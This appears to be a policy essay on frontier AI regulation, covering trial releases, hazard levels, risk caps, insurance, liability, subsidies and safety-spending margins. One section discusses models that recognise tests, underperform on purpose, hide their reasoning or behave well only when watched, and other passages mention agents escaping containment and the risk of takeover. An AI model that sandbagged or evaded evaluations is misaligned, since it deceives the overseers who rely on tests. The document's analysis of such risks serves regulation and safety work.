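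In their model, a developer sells to *N* households, and each user gets a benefit worth *b*, net of any harm to that user. But each additional user causes an expected harm *h* to every household, for instance through fraud or false information. The developer also bears χ times this harm. Immediate release is good for society if *b* is at least (*N* + χ)*h*. The developer, which can charge users the full *b*, releases as soon as *b* exceeds χ times the harm it expects.

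Suppose there are 1,000 households, each user gains $100, and the developer suffers as much harm as one household. Society should skip the trial only if each additional user costs every household less than about 10 cents. The developer would skip it whenever that cost is below $100, and an optimistic developer would skip it at even higher costs because it underestimates the harm.

The best size for the trial balances what the regulator learns against the harm that the trial itself does. The probability of learning whether the model is harmful is (*µ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *µ* is the number of users in the trial, *κ* is the number that guarantees an answer and *α* is between 0 and 1. Up to the maximum of *κ*, the best number of users is

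*µ* = *κ*(*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

Λ is the expected future benefit per person from the information, divided by the net harm from each trial user now. With a million households, *κ* = 10,000, *α* = 0.5 and Λ = 0.01, the regulator should allow 2,500 users, which gives a 50% chance of an answer. If each user did twice as much harm and the information were worth the same, Λ would halve and the best trial would have 625 users and a 25% chance of an answer. A more dangerous model should therefore have a smaller trial, even though the regulator is then less likely to get an answer.

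This rule's main advantage is that it works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. A limit of 2,500 users has the same effect whether the developer is optimistic or pessimistic. Making a developer pay for all the harm it caused would also work if the developer expected as much harm as the regulator did. But an optimistic developer would expect a small bill and release its model too widely. The regulator could adjust the charge if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but the developer would gain by misrepresenting its beliefs.

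Anthropic ran something close to such a trial in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as an example. More than 50 financial regulators also let firms try new products on limited numbers of customers.

The result has limits that matter for a law on frontier AI. The model has only one developer, so no company loses a lead while it waits. The rule caps the number of trial users but sets no minimum trial length, so it doesn't support any particular testing period. It also assumes the regulator judges the risk correctly. If the regulator is too fearful, the rule will keep useful AI models off the market.

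A trial also makes sense only if the developer can take the model back. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when release is irreversible, the two stages become a single decision to allow or forbid. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because anyone can keep a copy. Help with biological weapons raises a similar problem, because one malicious person among the 2,500 users might be enough to cause the harm. Limited release is therefore a good way to learn about harms that build up with many users, but regulators need laboratory tests for harms that a single user can cause.

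### Hazard levels with matching safeguards

A regulator with test results still needs a rule for what developers must do in response. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a policy proposal with no named author, would have federal agencies create a common scale of hazard levels and specify the safeguards for each. The agencies would include the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

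The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which require much stricter containment for a laboratory that studies Ebola than for one that studies a mild infection. With a scale like this, developers know in advance what they will have to build, and companies with equally dangerous models have to meet the same standard instead of each setting its own, as they do now.

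The comparison with biology works less well for measurement. Scientists can identify the virus in a freezer, and its capabilities don't depend on the laboratory's software, but a model's level is an uncertain estimate that can change with the tools available to it. The proposal doesn't define any levels or specify how far below a boundary the next set of safeguards should begin.

That omission could cause trouble with present tests. Suppose level three begins at a time horizon of 40 hours and level four at 160. A margin of 5.8 would require level-four safeguards from a measured 28 hours, so a model could need them while its best estimate was still in level two. The company could easily complain to a court or the newspapers. Agencies could prevent much of the confusion by defining the levels in measured scores, with the margin already included, and publishing the best estimate of the danger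 separately.

One overall level would also be too crude, and a separate level for each hazard would fit better. A model might be excellent at finding flaws in software but poor at biology, and protections against misuse in biology would then burden the developer without much benefit. How well the developer has to guard the model against theft, however, should depend on the highest of its levels, because a thief gets all of its abilities at once.

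Six months is quick for a group of federal agencies, but if the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every four months, it will nearly triple by the time the scale comes out. The agencies should therefore write at least one level for models that don't exist yet. They will have less evidence for that level, but developers will need to know about it early enough to build the safeguards.

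### A limit on risk itself

Hazard levels are based on what a model can do, but the danger also depends on how well its developer controls it. The AI Futures Project would prefer a risk cap, a legal upper limit on the estimated probability of a specified catastrophe. It suggests a limit of about a 1% chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover.

The group derives this number from an example covering the 18 months of full-speed progress after Automated Coder, a period Gan's model also uses. It supposes that there would then be a 75% chance of a takeover, and that good regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months of risk. If *r* is the risk in each company-month, a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover requires (1 − *r*)^54 = 0.6, which gives *r* = 0.94%, or roughly 1%.

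The cap is a compromise with what the group believes is achievable, not a safe level. The group itself calls it enormously high and compares it with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. Spread over the hours in a month, the 1% cap is about 14,000 times that limit, and a takeover would be far worse than a plane crash.

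The total risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how many companies there are. The group thinks domestic regulation could gain at most about a year. If the period lasted 30 months instead of 18 and every company used its full monthly allowance of 0.94%, the total risk would be 57% instead of 40%. With six companies over the original 18 months, it would be 64%. Under a monthly cap, the total can therefore grow as development slows or companies join. Dividing a fixed total among companies and months would prevent that, although any share for newcomers would have to come from existing companies' allowances.

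Despite these problems, the group considers the cap its best guess at the ideal rule, because a developer can meet it by whatever method reduces the danger most. It might choose a training method that needs ten times as much compute but produces a model whose reasoning people can follow. It might monitor its models more heavily, or give a named employee the power to switch off a model that misbehaves. A minimum share of compute rewards none of these choices. A risk cap also lets a developer move quickly when it has strong evidence that this is safe.

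Government would run the system by appointing several outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a future period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company complied. Assessors have to look ahead because they can't wait for a disaster to check an irreversible risk. They would have to consider what the company would do if its next model was stronger than expected, or if it caught a model trying to get into a data centre without monitoring.

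The method of averaging could decide whether a company passes. Suppose three assessors estimate the monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The mean is 1.2%, so the company fails, but it would pass if the law used the median, which is 0.5%. The mean gives more weight to a lone expert who has seen a real danger, but also to one who exaggerates.

A year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the assessor with the lower estimate was right. A company with a true monthly risk of 1% has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and one with a monthly risk of 3% has a 69% chance. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's risk report, for which companies voluntarily provided access, contains no numerical estimates. The group also warns that a badly run cap could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

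Part of the answer may be to cap smaller harms too, which the group also favours. Assessors could predict how often a company's agents would get past a security barrier in the next three months, and a regulator could compare their predictions with what happened. An assessor who predicts these escapes well may still be wrong about extinction, but one who repeatedly misjudges them should lose influence over the extinction estimate. Until assessors have a track record on such predictions, a regulator would do better to use their estimates alongside a capability trigger than to make a risk cap the only binding limit.

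### Models that recognise the test

All these rules depend on tests, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem that Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) also describes. If a model hides its abilities or behaves well only while people watch, another month of the same tests may only make people more confident in a wrong result. Opponents of mandatory testing can fairly object that the public would then trust a certificate that is weak evidence of safety.

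A capability test measures whether a model can do something, and the danger is that the model deliberately does badly. Testers can respond by training a copy of the model on the relevant tasks, which tends to bring out abilities the model had withheld. The AI Futures Project forecasts that this training, together with a review of the company's research by automated auditors, would probably detect deliberate underperformance in AI research tasks. The forecast is reasonable, but OpenAI's 2025 framework listed deliberate underperformance among the subjects for which the company was still developing advanced tests.

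A behaviour test checks whether a model will do something harmful when it has the chance. Training a copy doesn't help much here, because training changes the behaviour being tested. In the earlier example, testers needed 30,000 clean runs to rule out a fault more frequent than one in 10,000. If the model recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, they need 60,000 runs, and if it recognises 99%, they need 3 million. These figures assume that the model is equally likely to recognise every kind of test. But the most alarming situations are often the most artificial, so the most important tests may be the easiest to recognise.

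Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that the model has noticed a test, but this method may be becoming less reliable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* recounts that unnamed sources told Axios some unreleased models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. Nobody outside the companies can easily check that claim. OpenAI now measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. A law could require developers to take this measurement and keep a larger safety margin when detection is unreliable.

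A model is less likely to mistake real use for a test. A limited release like the one Guerreiro and colleagues propose has this advantage because the users and their requests are real. Monitoring employees' use of the model gives similar evidence earlier. Neither method would catch a model that waited for a rare opportunity, and both expose people to some of the harm that testing is meant to prevent.

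Because models may detect that they are being tested, regulators have good reason to treat a pass and a fail differently. A model that carries out a forbidden attack in a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the test, so a fail should be enough to require stronger safeguards. But a model may refuse only because it detected the test, so regulators should not remove safeguards on the basis of a pass alone.

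Regulators can also limit how far a surprisingly low score reduces a developer's obligations. Suppose a developer's last model had a time horizon of 20 hours, and its new one, trained with much more compute, scores only 15 hours when the trend predicts 40. The rule could treat the new model as a 40-hour model until the developer explains the difference. Some developers would then pay for safeguards on models that really were as weak as their scores suggested. They could avoid the expense by giving testers enough access to find out why the score was low.

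## Requiring financial reserves or insurance, and using prices instead

### What money at stake changes

Test results become weaker evidence as models learn to recognise tests, but a financial requirement doesn't depend on catching faults in advance. A developer that has to pay for any damage its model causes has a reason to look for faults that no examiner has thought of.

Companies can already owe damages when their carelessness hurts people, so a required reserve matters mainly when a company could not pay. Suppose a start-up with $500 million could cause an accident costing $2 billion. It can lose at most $500 million, so preventing the accident is worth only a quarter as much to its owners as to society. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. If the law requires it to hold $2 billion in safe assets before it releases the model, much as banks must hold capital against bad loans,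 it could lose the full $2 billion. The investors who provide the money will also want to know how the company controls its models.

Insurance turns a possible loss into a regular bill. To cover the $2 billion against an accident with a 1% chance each year, an insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year. If better containment halved the chance, the premium could fall by $10 million, which a manager will notice in next year's budget. The insurer has $2 billion of its own at risk, so it may send inspectors, refuse to cover a company with poor monitoring, or make the company pay the first $200 million of any claim.

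But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Because of this moral hazard, compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer's pricing and inspections reduce risk more than the cover increases it. A reserve avoids the problem but doesn't bring in an insurer to inspect the developer. Theory doesn't settle which is better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites work suggesting that reserves may suit companies that mainly control how likely an accident is, while insurance may suit those that mainly control how severe it is.

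### When insurance makes a developer safer

Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper. He argues that insurance can reduce harm only where existing pressures leave companies too careless, and only if insurers have both the means and the motive to correct this. Frontier AI meets some of the conditions:

| Condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Existing pressures leave companies too careless | Yes for disasters that harm outsiders, but much less for everyday product faults |
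| Customers are few and large, so inspecting each is worth the cost | Yes |
| The insurer has enough at stake to study the danger before claims arrive | No, because existing policies exclude or limit most catastrophes |
| The insurer specialises in the industry, or its customers own it | Only for smaller product risks |
| Liability law is clear, strict and stable | No, since there are almost no court decisions to go by |
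| Insurers can foresee the danger | Partly, because the technology changes quickly |

Trout expected frontier developers' main problem to be that they were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm they cause, but found otherwise. He asked whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. In 2025 it seemed plausible that a $20 billion bill would bankrupt OpenAI or Anthropic, but by mid-2026 Anthropic could have paid it more than six times over from its cash and short-term investments. Trout also has a hunch, consistent with these figures, that the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wouldn't act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. A reserve of this size would change a small developer's incentives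 far more than a frontier company's.

Trout thinks the larger problems are the race for customers, safety research that rivals can copy, a reputation that the whole industry shares, and founders who underestimate rare dangers. The developer that builds fastest may be the one that most underestimates the risk. An insurer covering all the leading developers gains nothing when one of them wins the race, so it has less reason to share their optimism about the risk.

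The evidence from other industries is mixed. According to Trout, insurance appears to have made companies more careful about catastrophic pollution such as oil spills, but sometimes less careful about frequent, minor pollution. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds. Yet it was already insuring American plants at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, though nobody can say how many other accidents its inspections prevented.

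Insurers can also save money by preventing lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout cites cyber insurers, some of which hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, reduces this problem because there is less to argue about in court.

Insurance against AI risks would also be hard to price. Insurers have handled known dangers fairly well, even when they could only guess how often they would occur, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. With AI, they might have to base premiums on crude measures such as the size of a developer's operations. A developer would then save money by deploying its models less widely, but not by containing them better. Insurers could partly correct this by refusing to cover any developer that lacked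 specified protections.

### A mutual insurer that pays for research

The details of a mandate determine whether insurers do any of this. If a law required thousands of AI companies to carry $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, Trout expects insurers to exclude catastrophes where they could and otherwise wait to learn the risk from claims. He would instead require only the few leading developers to insure, each with at least about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes. They could not use a captive, an insurance company that a developer owns and that covers only that developer.

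Commercial insurers probably wouldn't offer such policies. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6–10% of the sum covered a year for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and that coverage would probably become unavailable well below $2 billion. A 10% annual premium would be fair if the insurer expected to pay out in full once every ten years, so most of it is probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

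Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators did this after Three Mile Island. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only members of an industry institute that inspects plants, and the inspection results affect premiums. If AI developers failed to agree on a mutual, the government could force commercial insurers to jointly provide cover at a higher price.

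Because every leading developer would have to join, a mutual could also act as a joint venture for safety research. All members would pay for the research and benefit from it, so none could leave it to the others. Members could also vote on safety practices through the mutual and lend it engineers.

However, the earlier spending model suggests that the insurance itself would give little reason to fund safety research. With the same invented figures, an insurer gains from the first dollar of research only if a catastrophe would cost it more than $20 billion, so a mutual that owed $2 billion would spend nothing on research just to save on claims. Its members have much more at stake, and the mutual could serve as the binding pact that doubled safety spending in the earlier example of five developers. The increase would then come mostly from compulsory membership, so a lawmaker who mainly wanted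 the research could charge developers a levy for it without requiring insurance.

Trout expects a mutual to support research that bears on its members' current products, such as ways to control untrustworthy AI agents, but not speculative new ways of building AI. Negligence law could narrow its interests further, because a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge carelessness by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. A new safety method can raise the standard for every member, so an insurer that covers them all may prefer not to develop one. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not the company was careless, so it has more reason to prevent the harm.

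### Losses larger than the company

Some of the disasters people fear from AI would cost more than any developer is worth. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

Take a developer worth $1 trillion whose model could do $10 trillion of harm. The owners can lose the company but no more, so their loss stops at $1 trillion. Lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point saves society $100 billion in expected losses but saves the owners only $10 billion. If the risk starts at 10% and responds to safety spending as in the earlier model (*k* = 0.5), the difference is as follows:

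| | Where the owners stop | Where society would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $7.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Remaining risk of catastrophe | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Society's expected loss | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The limit can even lead the developer to choose the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose one design has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and another has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 trillion. The owners' expected loss is $10 billion with the first and $5 billion with the second, so they prefer the second, even though its expected harm to society is five times as large.

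Requiring this developer to set aside $100 billion wouldn't change either calculation, because the money is already part of the $1 trillion that the owners could lose. The reserve would help victims, though, because much of a developer's value lies in expected profits and in staff who can leave, and a bankruptcy court can't hand these over as compensation. A protected reserve guarantees victims something, but $100 billion would cover only one cent of each dollar of damage. Full deterrence would take a reserve of $10 trillion, ten times what the company is worth.

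Commercial insurance runs out much sooner. A $20 billion policy would pay 0.2% of the harm. Even the combined spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion, would cover about a ninth of it.

If an AI system took permanent control or killed most people, a reserve would be useless, since nobody could collect it or repair the damage. The developer's owners would lose everything whether or not the law had made them set money aside. Trout accepts that insurers can't cover such an event but expects precautions against smaller disasters to make it less likely too. This is reasonable for containment, because an agent may have to escape before it can either steal from a bank or seize power. It's less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, since the insurer would see no smaller accidents beforehand.

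### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe costs more than the company that caused it can pay, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and models it on state funds through which insurers pay claims owed by a bankrupt competitor.

Suppose the $1 trillion developer has four rivals of the same value. Together the five could pay $5 trillion, or half the harm. If they acted as one to protect that $5 trillion, under the spending model they would spend $11.0 billion on the first developer's safety, compared with the $7.8 billion its owners would choose and the $12.4 billion that is best for society.

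The rule would give each company a strong reason to watch the others. If the first developer has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, each rival faces an expected loss of $10 billion. An inspection that cost $100 million and halved the risk would reduce each rival's expected loss by $5 billion, so any one rival would gain by paying for it alone. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on common practices and accept outside audits. The audits would be particularly important because a developer won't readily let a competitor's engineers examine its newest model. He would also exempt safety agreements from competition law if there was any doubt about their legality.

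In 1975, Congress made all American nuclear reactor operators share the costs of a major accident above a certain amount. Trout notes that they still did not set up a mutual or effective system of self-policing until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later. He suspects that they gave this liability little thought because they would owe the money only after an accident. If he is right, AI developers should pay into a common fund each year rather than only after an accident.

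Friedman wants riskier developers to pay a larger share of the cost, and suggests measuring risk by compute, model size and AI revenue. But these mostly measure how big a developer is. Two companies of equal size would owe the same even if one guarded its models well and the other didn't, so neither could lower its share by being more careful. To reward care, the formula would need to include inspection results or past containment failures.

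Sharing can also create moral hazard, because the company that causes the harm bears less of it. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make that company spend everything it has before the others pay, but he worries that this could destroy a developer on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. The law could instead require the others to contribute only above a fixed sum, and have the responsible company repay them over time. In the $10 trillion example, unlimited sharing would bankrupt all four companies, including any whose help the government needed to contain the damage. Limiting each company's contribution would prevent this but leave more of the harm unpaid.

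### Charging for risk and paying for safety

A safety floor fixes how much safety work developers must do but leaves the cost uncertain. A tax or subsidy instead sets a price and lets developers decide how much to do at that price. This works well when some companies can reduce danger much more cheaply than others, because the cheapest reductions happen first. It works less well when the aim is to keep developers from crossing a danger threshold, since a developer might pay the tax and cross it anyway.

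A tax on risk could cover losses beyond what a developer can pay in damages. If the $1 trillion developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing the $10 trillion harm, the harm exceeds what its owners can lose by $9 trillion, or $9 billion a year in expectation. A tax of that amount would make the owners take the whole harm into account, and halving the risk would save them $4.5 billion a year in tax. The company would pay while it was still solvent. Trout has proposed a similar scheme in which the government would act as the insurer of last resort, charge premiums for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and spend the money on safety.

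The tax requires an estimate of the probability, as a risk cap does. If assessors put the annual risk at 1% instead of 0.1%, the bill rises to $90 billion, which might force the company to close. Charging only for actual harm avoids the estimate, but Guerreiro and colleagues found that it fails when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Any tax would probably have to start well below the full expected harm and rise as the estimates improved.

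Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, makes the case for rewards. He argues that American politics currently leaves little room for mandates, whereas tax credits and government contracts impose no costs on developers and give legislators something easy to support. The money would go to four kinds of reward:

- tax credits for developers' safety research
- a credit, of perhaps 10%, for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate
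- preference in government purchasing, along with faster security clearances and access to government data
- public honours, such as a presidential medal for safety research

Arbel's model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and its credit changed where they spent it. Hundreds of these treatments later won approval. But nobody can yet judge safety research as clearly as regulators could tell which disease a drug was for and whether it worked.

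A modest credit would also do little in the spending model. If the government repays a fraction *c* of safety spending, the developer spends ln(1/(1 − *c*))/*k* more. For the $1 trillion company, a 20% credit adds about $0.45 billion, a tenth of the shortfall. Eliminating the shortfall would take a 90% credit and cost the government $11.2 billion, of which $7.0 billion would pay for work the company would have done anyway. The 90% credit could still be worthwhile, because it would reduce society's expected losses by $18 billion. Legislators could save much of the money by paying only for increases over past spending.

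Arbel acknowledges that companies might claim the credit for capability research. He thinks elaborate schemes to do so would make no economic sense, because developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities and the subsidy would be small by comparison. This underestimates relabelling, since a company could claim the credit just by changing how it describes research it had already planned.

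Businesses have little reason to care how securely a developer contains its models. The credit for customers would give them one by lowering the price of certified services. It could also influence foreign developers, as American tax breaks for energy-efficient products did with foreign manufacturers. But the certificate would have done nothing about the attack on Hugging Face unless it covered how developers run their unreleased models. The credit would also be expensive. If all of Anthropic's customers had qualified in the first half of 2026, a 10% credit would have cost about $1.6 billion, more than four times what the company appears to have spent on safety compute. The credit would also encourage people to use more AI by making it cheaper, whereas a tax on risk would discourage the riskiest use.

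Honours cost much less. Arbel points to a federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but companies that are already careful are more likely to join.

Publicly funding research doesn't require changing a company's incentives. Trout calls public grants essential for exploratory safety research, which costs a lot at the start and benefits everyone. Developers can still free ride, cutting their own spending on shared research by as much as government contributes. Governments should therefore favour work that developers wouldn't do, such as the new ways of building AI that Trout doubts a mutual would fund.

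### California's withdrawn ballot measure

Proposal 25-0034, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), would have taken the principle that those who cause harm should pay for it and applied it to almost everything a frontier developer does. Developers would have had to prevent, reduce or compensate for five kinds of harm: lost jobs, safety risks, loss of human control, threats to democracy and concentration of power. A new state commission would have judged their plans. If the commission made a company pay in advance for expected job losses, and those losses didn't occur within three years, the company would have got its money back.

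Fees from developers would have funded the commission, with an annual charge of up to 0.5% of a developer's California revenue, capped at $20 million. A company with $4 billion in California revenue could reach the cap. The charge was meant to pay for the regulator rather than to tax risk, so a developer would not have paid less for making its models safer.

In the most original part, the commission could have delayed a company's more capable models for up to 180 days if its protections were inadequate and a certified competitor had shown that better ones were practical. A company that broke such an order risked a penalty of up to 20% of its Californian revenue during the violation. Developers would have gained a commercial advantage from setting a higher standard, because their rivals would have had to catch up before moving ahead. But the commission could not have used these orders to delay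 the whole industry, or to delay a company for lacking a practice that no company had adopted. The power therefore would not have covered a danger that every developer neglected, though emergency orders were available for imminent catastrophes.

Oldham withdrew the proposal, according to a notice to county election officials dated 26 February (Hackeling, *Initiative*, 2026), and it was not on the November ballot (Ballotpedia, *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*). He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026), which draws on a Politico interview. OpenAI had asked California's political ethics regulator to investigate his connections after learning that his stepsister worked at Anthropic. Anthropic said it had nothing to do with the proposal and opposed it. Oldham,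 who had no campaign experience, said he had only wanted to raise awareness. The withdrawal is therefore little evidence of whether voters would support such a law.

### Can liability replace a required minimum?

Supporters of liability have a good argument against requiring fixed shares of compute or fixed testing periods. A regulator who demands 25% of compute for safety or a month of tests is guessing at what will make a model safe, while the developer knows its own systems and can choose the cheapest effective precaution. A company that must pay for any harm also has to consider dangers that no rule lists, and it gains nothing by relabelling other research as safety work or letting a model sit untested for a month. Friedman adds that a rule can be out of date before regulators finish writing it. Liability also encourages precautions before any harm occurs, just as a builder who would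 have to pay for a fall checks the scaffolding first.

Courts act only after the harm, but the threat of paying later can influence a developer today. It does so only if the developer thinks the accident could happen, expects to lose in court and has the money to pay, and if its managers care about a bill that may arrive after they have left. These conditions often hold for a faulty product that costs a customer money, but are much less likely to hold for a rare catastrophe, especially one in which a criminal misused the model and the developer can dispute its share of the blame.

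Court cases are also slow compared with AI progress. At the pace assumed earlier, the length of tasks that models can do would double nine times during a three-year case over what precautions the developer should have taken. And if an agent escapes but does no damage, there may be nobody with grounds to sue, even though the same flaw could cause a disaster next time. A regulator enforcing a containment rule, or an insurer inspecting the developer, can respond to the escape itself.

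Companies sometimes lead on safety without a mandate. Arbel gives the example of Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and shared the design, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. The case for relying on incentives is strongest for harms to the customer, and for harms that a court could trace to the developer and the developer could pay for.

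For larger harms, companies have to pay before the accident, and most won't do so voluntarily. Trout's plan is a mandate, and Arbel presents rewards as a way to learn what future mandates should require. Neither claims that incentives make regulation unnecessary. A lawmaker who prefers insurance to a minimum safety standard still has to decide how much cover developers must carry, whether $2 billion or $20 billion.

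## Setting the size of the margin

Drafters can set the size of the margin by weighing costs against benefits, copying an industry that already keeps margins, or starting with a small margin and adjusting it. Weighing costs against benefits is the most direct method, but it requires figures that nobody has measured.

### What removing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). If the danger arrives within ten years, that comes to about 12% of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

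The 12% is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones uses the same exponential curve as the earlier spending model. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If future generations are given no weight, as in his baseline, the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

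The estimate changes a lot with the inputs. It falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as the present population. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

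These figures appear to be much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only $33,000 at Jones's own value of life. Jones seems to have mismatched his units. He measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' income, so he counts each life ten times in the baseline. Once this is corrected, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Of the 11 variations he reports, only the one that values a future generation still justifies any spending.

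Zero is no better as a guide, because it follows from an assumption that safety spending achieves very little. A year's GDP is about $29 trillion, and Jones has no evidence that halving the removable risk would cost that much. The corrected equations, with his other baseline values, give these results:

| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Best spending a year |
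|---|---|---|
| $29 trillion | 0% | $0 |
| $2.9 trillion | 2.0% | $585 billion |
| $290 billion | 0.5% | $156 billion |
| $29 billion | 0.09% | $25 billion |
| $2.9 billion | 0.01% | $3.5 billion |

The best amount to spend on safety is highest when safety is moderately expensive. If safety is cheap, a small sum removes most of the risk, and if it is far too expensive, people are better off keeping their money. Even the $3.5 billion in the last row is about five times what Anthropic appears to spend on safety compute in a year, although governments and all developers would share the cost.

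None of these figures translates directly into a safety floor. One percent of GDP is about nine times Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, so most of that sum would have to come from taxes. Jones says he can't give an exact number, as Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure by a different method. They calculate that even if the risk is near the bottom of the range that AI experts give, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate it. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But the 10%, like the 12% in Jones's calculation, is for removing the whole risk, which no available measure would do.

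### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input of the earlier spending model at a time shows how much depends on the harm to society (*H*) and on how effectively spending reduces the risk (*k*). The amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Change | Developer spends | Best for society | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0.5, *H* = 10,000, starting risk 10%) | 3.2 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| *k* falls to 0.25 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 18.4 |
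| *H* rises tenfold | 3.2 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| Starting risk falls to 5% | 1.8 | 11.0 | 9.2 |

A tenfold error in the estimated harm changes the answer by $4.6 billion, whereas a twofold error in the estimated effectiveness doubles it. People argue mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, but a good estimate of *k* would help a drafter more.

Nobody can measure any of the three for an event that has never happened. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, objects to catastrophe figures that look precise and urges people to examine how a disaster could actually happen. That advice is useful for estimating *k*, because some of the steps that could lead to disaster happen often enough to count. Suppose a developer spends another $100 million on containment and its agents then escape six times a year instead of ten.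 The regulator could roughly estimate how much containment spending reduces escapes, although with so few escapes some of the drop may be luck. The estimate would not apply to spending on other dangers.

Economists can set an upper limit on worthwhile spending without knowing the exact value of *k*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result from Gordon and Loeb's work on computer security spending. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss without it. In the spending model, the developer's expected loss is $10 billion, so its limit is $3.7 billion, and it chooses to spend $3.2 billion. But society's expected loss is $1 trillion, so the limit is $368 billion, about 30 times the best amount for society. The rule can help identify a wasteful budget for a small risk, but it hardly limits spending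 when the possible harm is enormous.

### Margins in electricity

Electricity planners keep more generating capacity than they expect to need. If demand peaks at 100 gigawatts and the plants can supply 115, the reserve margin is 15%. For decades, American planners have sized the margin so that supply falls short on about one day in ten years. They use past records to simulate demand and breakdowns, then add capacity until shortages are that rare. This generally takes a margin of more than 10%, according to EPRI's *Regional Standards*, and California uses 15%.

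The calculation is careful, but its target of one shortage in ten years is a convention. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The Value of Resource Adequacy* (2011) points out that the method doesn't test whether the reserve is worth its cost, and that avoiding one shortage in ten years brings little economic benefit compared with the cost of extra plants. TIEC, which represents large industrial electricity users in Texas, calls the standard antiquated and arbitrary, though its members would also pay less if the reserve shrank. In Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1-in-10 standard*, one article calls the criterion highly conservative, and another warns that a much smaller reserve might cost more than some analyses suggest. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2021) proposes keeping the standard and adding a cost-benefit analysis.

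The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* found that electricity regions with the same reliability target, one day of supply shortfall in ten years, define and count that day so differently that their reserve margins differ by more than five percentage points. That gap is as large as the whole safety floor in some AI proposals.

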